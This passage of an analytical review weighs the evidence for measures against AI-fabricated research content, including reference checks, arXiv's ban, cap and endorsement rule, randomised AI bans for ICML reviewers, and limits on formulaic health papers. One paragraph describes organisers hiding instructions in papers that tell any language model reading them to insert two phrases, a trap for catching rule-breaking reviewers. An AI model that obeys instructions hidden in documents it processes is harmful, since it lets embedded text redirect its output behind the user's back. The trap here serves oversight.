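The journal figure also leaves out a journal's main defence, rejecting the whole paper, because Zhao and colleagues could compare a preprint with its published version only if one existed. Suppose 100 nonexistent references appear in preprints submitted to journals, and 40 of them are in papers that no journal ever accepts. If 85.3% of the other 60 survive, about 51 of the original 100 reach print, so the rate for journals as a whole would be about 51%. It is unknown how many preprints with nonexistent references never find a journal, and a rejected author can always try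 another one.

Both rates cover papers up to August 2025, so they are a baseline for the reference checks and bans that followed. Someone will need to repeat the measurement to find out whether the checks and bans have lowered either rate.

### Automatic reference checks

Reference checks have the clearest direct effect. ACL 2026 used one to reject more than 100 papers that had already passed peer review, so it is certain, even without a comparison group, that the check kept them out of the proceedings.

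Checking papers at submission has a smaller effect, because reviewers would have rejected many of them anyway. If a quarter of the 21 submissions that USENIX Security rejected over their references would otherwise have been accepted, the check kept about five of them out of print. It also saved reviewers from reading the other 16.

Other venues, including ICLR, have begun checking but have not published results that would allow such an estimate. *CiteAnchor* (2026), which presents a new reference checker, reports that NeurIPS also used automated checks in 2026 and passed the flagged references to human reviewers. No count of rejected papers seems to be public.

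The number of rejected papers doesn't show how many affected papers were published. That would take an audit of the papers published at ACL 2026, preferably using the method of *HalluCitation Matters*, whose count of nearly 300 affected papers in 2024 and 2025 provides a baseline. At EMNLP 2025, the last conference in that audit, 3.7% of papers were affected. A share well below 1% at ACL 2026 would be good evidence that the check worked, and a comparison with a conference in the same field that hadn't checked would strengthen it.

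It is also unclear whether checks make authors more careful. If they did, the fabrication rate among submissions would be lower in a venue's second year of checking, but most venues have checked for only one year. Even if the rate fell, part of the drop could come from authors replacing false references with real papers they hadn't read.

Nobody seems to have traced what happened to the rejected papers either. The effect of one venue's check on the literature as a whole depends on how many authors correct their reference lists and how many send the same manuscript to a journal that doesn't check.

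Denny and colleagues report that some computing education venues now list fabricated references among the grounds for desk rejection. If they repeat their search for false references on later proceedings, they can compare venues that adopted the rule with venues that didn't. This may soon provide a cleaner test of whether the rule reduces fabrication, although the numbers will be small.

### arXiv's ban, cap and endorsement rule

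No published evidence shows whether arXiv's one-year ban has reduced nonexistent references. Thomas Dietterich announced it in May 2026, and all the large audits use data from before then. arXiv hasn't published a count of suspensions.

Submissions rose by 4.4% in October, the first month with a cap of two submissions a month, from the 40,363 that Boboris gives for September to the 42,152 that Times Higher Education reported. October is a day longer than September, so submissions per day rose by only about 1%.

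Submissions to arXiv doubled between September 2024 and September 2026, growing about 2.8% a month. At that rate, arXiv would have received about 41,500 submissions in October without the cap, slightly fewer than it did receive. So there is no sign that the cap reduced the total. But one month is very little evidence, and growth had probably been faster than average just before the cap, in which case the 41,500 estimate is too low.

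Who submits can also change without affecting the total. Prolific submitters may have sent in fewer papers while everyone else sent in more, or they may have asked co-authors to submit for them. None of this shows how many of the 42,152 papers contained nonexistent references.

arXiv introduced a rule that newcomers need an endorsement from an established author, first in mathematics on 10 December 2025 and then in all other subjects on 21 January 2026. In *The Hidden Costs of Gatekeeping in Open Science*, Wang (2026) used the six-week gap for a difference-in-differences test, comparing 30 mathematics categories under the new rule with 107 other categories.

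Newcomers' share of mathematics submissions fell by 6.1% relative to the other subjects. Wang estimates a larger fall of 13.3% across all of arXiv, but this estimate is less certain because arXiv had no comparison group once the rule covered every subject. The share fell most in economics and quantitative biology, by nearly 50% each, and by about 21% in computer science. When Wang analysed the subjects separately, the falls in physics and mathematics were too small to distinguish from zero.

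Wang also checked whether authors had moved to other servers. After the rule began, the number of newcomers in arXiv's quantitative biology section fell from 3.3 a day to 1.5, while bioRxiv's submissions rose from about 178 a day to 202. Wang takes this as evidence that biologists switched servers. Some may have, but arXiv lost fewer than two newcomers a day and bioRxiv gained about 24 papers, so switching can explain less than a tenth of bioRxiv's growth. The comparison rules out a general slump in biology submissions as the reason for arXiv's fall.

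The endorsement rule could plausibly reduce fabrication. Zhao and colleagues found that arXiv papers with nonexistent references were much more likely than others to have a last author with no publications before 2023. But Wang counted newcomers without examining what their papers cited, so the study can't show whether the rule kept out careless authors or honest beginners who knew nobody to ask for an endorsement.

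Even with new audits, researchers will find it hard to separate the effects of arXiv's measures, because arXiv restricted computer science reviews, tightened endorsement, announced the ban and capped submissions within twelve months. If the rate of nonexistent references falls in 2026, any of these measures or better chatbots could be the cause. Wang had a comparison group only because arXiv started with mathematics. If arXiv had introduced the ban or the cap one subject at a time, researchers could have tested them the same way.

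### Bans on AI in peer review

*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) is the best-designed study of any AI rule in scientific publishing. It reports the results of two policies for reviewers that ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference with 24,661 submissions, tried at the same time. One policy banned language models from every stage of reviewing. The other let reviewers use them to understand a paper and polish their own writing, but not to judge the paper or draft the review.

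Authors could insist on the ban for their papers, and reviewers could state a preference. The organisers then randomly assigned a policy to 1,920 reviewers who had said they would accept either and whose papers allowed both. The ban went to 1,008 reviewers and the permissive policy to 912. About 940 papers had at least one reviewer from each group, so the researchers could compare reviews of the same paper under both policies.

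Random assignment avoids most of the problems in the other studies. Both groups had access to the same AI models and worked to the same deadline. Reviewers couldn't switch groups, and the group without the ban provided a direct comparison.

The ban reduced the share of reviews with signs of AI by about a fifth. Kim and colleagues ran Pangram on 500 reviews written under each policy and found such signs in 51.8% of reviews under the ban, compared with 64.6% under the permissive policy.

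More than half of the reviews written under a total ban still showed signs of AI. Some of those reviewers may have complied, since the policy allowed spelling and grammar checkers and Pangram often flags human writing that software has polished. In the researchers' anonymous survey after reviewing ended, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using a language model. That figure is probably too low, because the survey was voluntary and the organisers had excluded reviewers they had caught breaking the rules. The true violation rate is likely between these two figures.

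Compliance was no better under the permissive policy, where 36.5% of reviewers reported at least one use it prohibited. Reviewers who broke either policy often cited their workload or said they weren't sure what was allowed.

The organisers enforced the ban by hiding instructions in each paper it covered, telling any language model that read the paper to include two particular phrases in its output. They drew the phrases from a list of about 170,000, so a reviewer was very unlikely to use both by accident. They estimated the chance of even one false accusation among 53,000 reviews at about 1 in 10,000, and people checked every case.

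The trap caught 398 reviewers who had also submitted papers to the conference, and the organisers desk-rejected 497 of their submissions. It flagged about 1.5% of the reviews written under the ban, a small fraction of the violations that reviewers admitted to. The trap provides far stronger proof than a detector score, but it could catch only reviewers who gave a chatbot the PDF itself, rather than a few pasted paragraphs, and left the phrases in their reviews.

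In a second experiment, the organisers moved 1,686 randomly chosen papers from the permissive policy to the ban. The ban made almost no difference to decisions. ICML accepted 27.0% of the papers under the ban and 26.5% of the others, and their average scores were 3.31 and 3.32 out of 6, respectively. Reviews under the permissive policy were about 7% longer.

Kim and colleagues didn't count nonexistent references in the accepted papers or invented claims in the reviews, so their experiment can't show whether banning AI helps reviewers catch fabrication or makes them miss more of it. Running a reference checker on both groups of accepted papers would take little work, but it might not answer the question. ICML accepted only about 455 of the 1,686 papers. If 2% of those had a nonexistent reference, that would be about nine papers, too few to detect anything but a very large difference between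 the groups.

AACR's journals introduced a similar ban in late 2023. Evanko and Di Natale found that the number of reviews with detectable AI text fell from 46 to 34 in the last quarter of that year, then resumed its steady rise. They describe the drop as more than 50%, but a fall from 46 to 34 is 26%.

Even 26% may be an overestimate, because the counts are small and the difference of 12 is only about 1.3 times the variation expected by chance between two such quarters. There was also no comparison group. In 2024, 4.8% of the journals' reviews contained detectable AI text, so the ban had not ended the practice.

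The two results are compatible. If a ban cuts AI use by a fifth while use would otherwise have doubled, use still rises by 60%, and a journal that looks only at its own figures will conclude that the ban failed. The ICML experiment could detect the reduction because it had a comparison group of reviewers who were not under the ban.

### Restrictions on formulaic health papers

The sharpest fall after a new rule was in a different kind of problem paper, one that reports a correlation found in a large public health dataset. Anyone can search these datasets for correlations, and AI tools make it quick to turn each result into a paper. The data are usually real, so these papers aren't fabricated in the way a nonexistent reference is, but they include many false findings, and some probably come from paper mills. Their decline shows what can happen when a publisher enforces a rule and editors can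 see at a glance whether a paper complies.

Frontiers was one of the first publishers to act. In July 2024 it began rejecting Mendelian randomisation studies, which use genetic differences to infer whether one trait causes another, if they relied only on publicly available health data. Authors had to add new experiments, data from their own institution or other independent validation. In *Cutting through fast-churn science* (2025), the publisher reports that submissions of such studies fell by 61% in the first month and by more than 70% by September 2025, by which time it had rejected 5,513 of them.

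Publication delay doesn't affect these figures, because Frontiers counted submissions. The size and speed of the fall make the rule the most likely cause. Frontiers' data also contain a rough comparison group, because the publisher didn't explicitly extend the rule to studies based on NHANES, a US government survey of health and nutrition, until May 2025. The number of these submissions kept growing into 2025, even though Frontiers was already screening them.

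A weakness of that comparison is that the same authors could have switched from one kind of formulaic paper to the other. *Cutting through fast-churn science* describes a wave of NHANES papers following the spike in Mendelian randomisation. If some authors switched, the rule reduced one type of submission partly by increasing the other. Frontiers also gives no figures from other publishers, where authors could have sent their rejected papers.

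Other journals followed. *Epidemiological Alchemy in the AI Era Comes Under Close Scrutiny* (Ide and Nakayama, 2026) reports that PLOS and Frontiers announced they would no longer consider studies based solely on NHANES. *Expert Opinion on Drug Safety* went further in late July 2025 and stopped accepting papers that search for drug side effects in FAERS, the US drug regulator's database of reported reactions. Journals published about 100 such papers in 2021 and 600 in 2024, and the 2025 total had already passed 600 by mid-September, according to Retraction Watch's *Journal bans drug safety database papers as they flood the literature* (2025).

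Across all publishers, the number of papers based on heavily used health datasets had not visibly fallen by the end of 2025. Spick, Onoja and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity*, counted papers based on nine such datasets, including NHANES and FAERS. The total rose from 7,655 in 2022 to 23,005 in 2025, about 11,600 more than the trend from 2014 to 2022 would predict. The number of papers using FinnGen, a Finnish genetic resource on which many Mendelian randomisation studies rely, was 5.5 times as high in 2025 as in 2022, although Frontiers had been turning such studies away since mid-2024.

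This fits the idea that authors went elsewhere but doesn't prove it. Spick and colleagues compared 2022 with 2025, so we can't tell from their totals whether growth slowed once the restrictions began. Many of the 2025 papers were also submitted before the NHANES and FAERS restrictions existed, and the researchers warn that recent policy changes may alter the pattern.

*Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era* found that the share of NHANES papers examining the same cause and the same outcome as another paper rose from 0.5% in 2022 (12 of 2,535) to 3.8% in 2024 (198 of 5,182). Five journals published 44% of all the redundant papers, so restrictions at a few journals could make a large difference. These figures are a good baseline for testing later whether restrictions work, and a fall in the share across all journals in 2026 would be much better evidence than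 a fall at one publisher.

### How strong the evidence is

The table rates confidence that each measure has reduced nonexistent references or other fabricated content. There are almost no retractions or misconduct findings for AI fabrication whose effect could be tested. When Topaz's group checked, publishers had acted on fewer than 2% of the affected papers it had found, and the recent federal misconduct summaries don't mention AI.

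| Measure | Best evidence | Design | Result | Confidence that fabrication fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference checks | ACL 2026's rejections | Count of papers removed after acceptance | Over 100 affected papers kept out | High at that venue; unknown across the literature |
| arXiv moderation | Zhao and colleagues | Rejected and accepted manuscripts compared | About 21% of nonexistent references stopped | Moderate, as a side effect |
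| Journal review | Zhao and colleagues | Preprints compared with published versions | About 15% gone by publication | Moderate, but a small effect |
| Disclosure rules | He and Bu | Comparison group, policy dates unknown | AI text grew equally with and without a policy | Low; fabrication not measured |
| arXiv's one-year ban | None | None | No count since May 2026 | Unknown |
| arXiv's monthly cap | Times Higher Education | One month before and after | Submissions rose 4.4% | Unknown; no fall in submissions |
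| arXiv's endorsement rule | Wang | Difference-in-differences | Newcomers down 6% to 13% | Unknown; fabrication not measured |
| AI bans for reviewers | Kim and colleagues | Randomised experiment | Reviews with signs of AI down by a fifth | Unknown; fabrication not measured |
| Limits on formulaic health papers | *Cutting through fast-churn science* | Before and after at one publisher | Submissions of one type down over 70% | Not a test of fabrication; good evidence of fewer submissions there |
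| Retractions and misconduct findings | None | None | Too few cases | Unknown |
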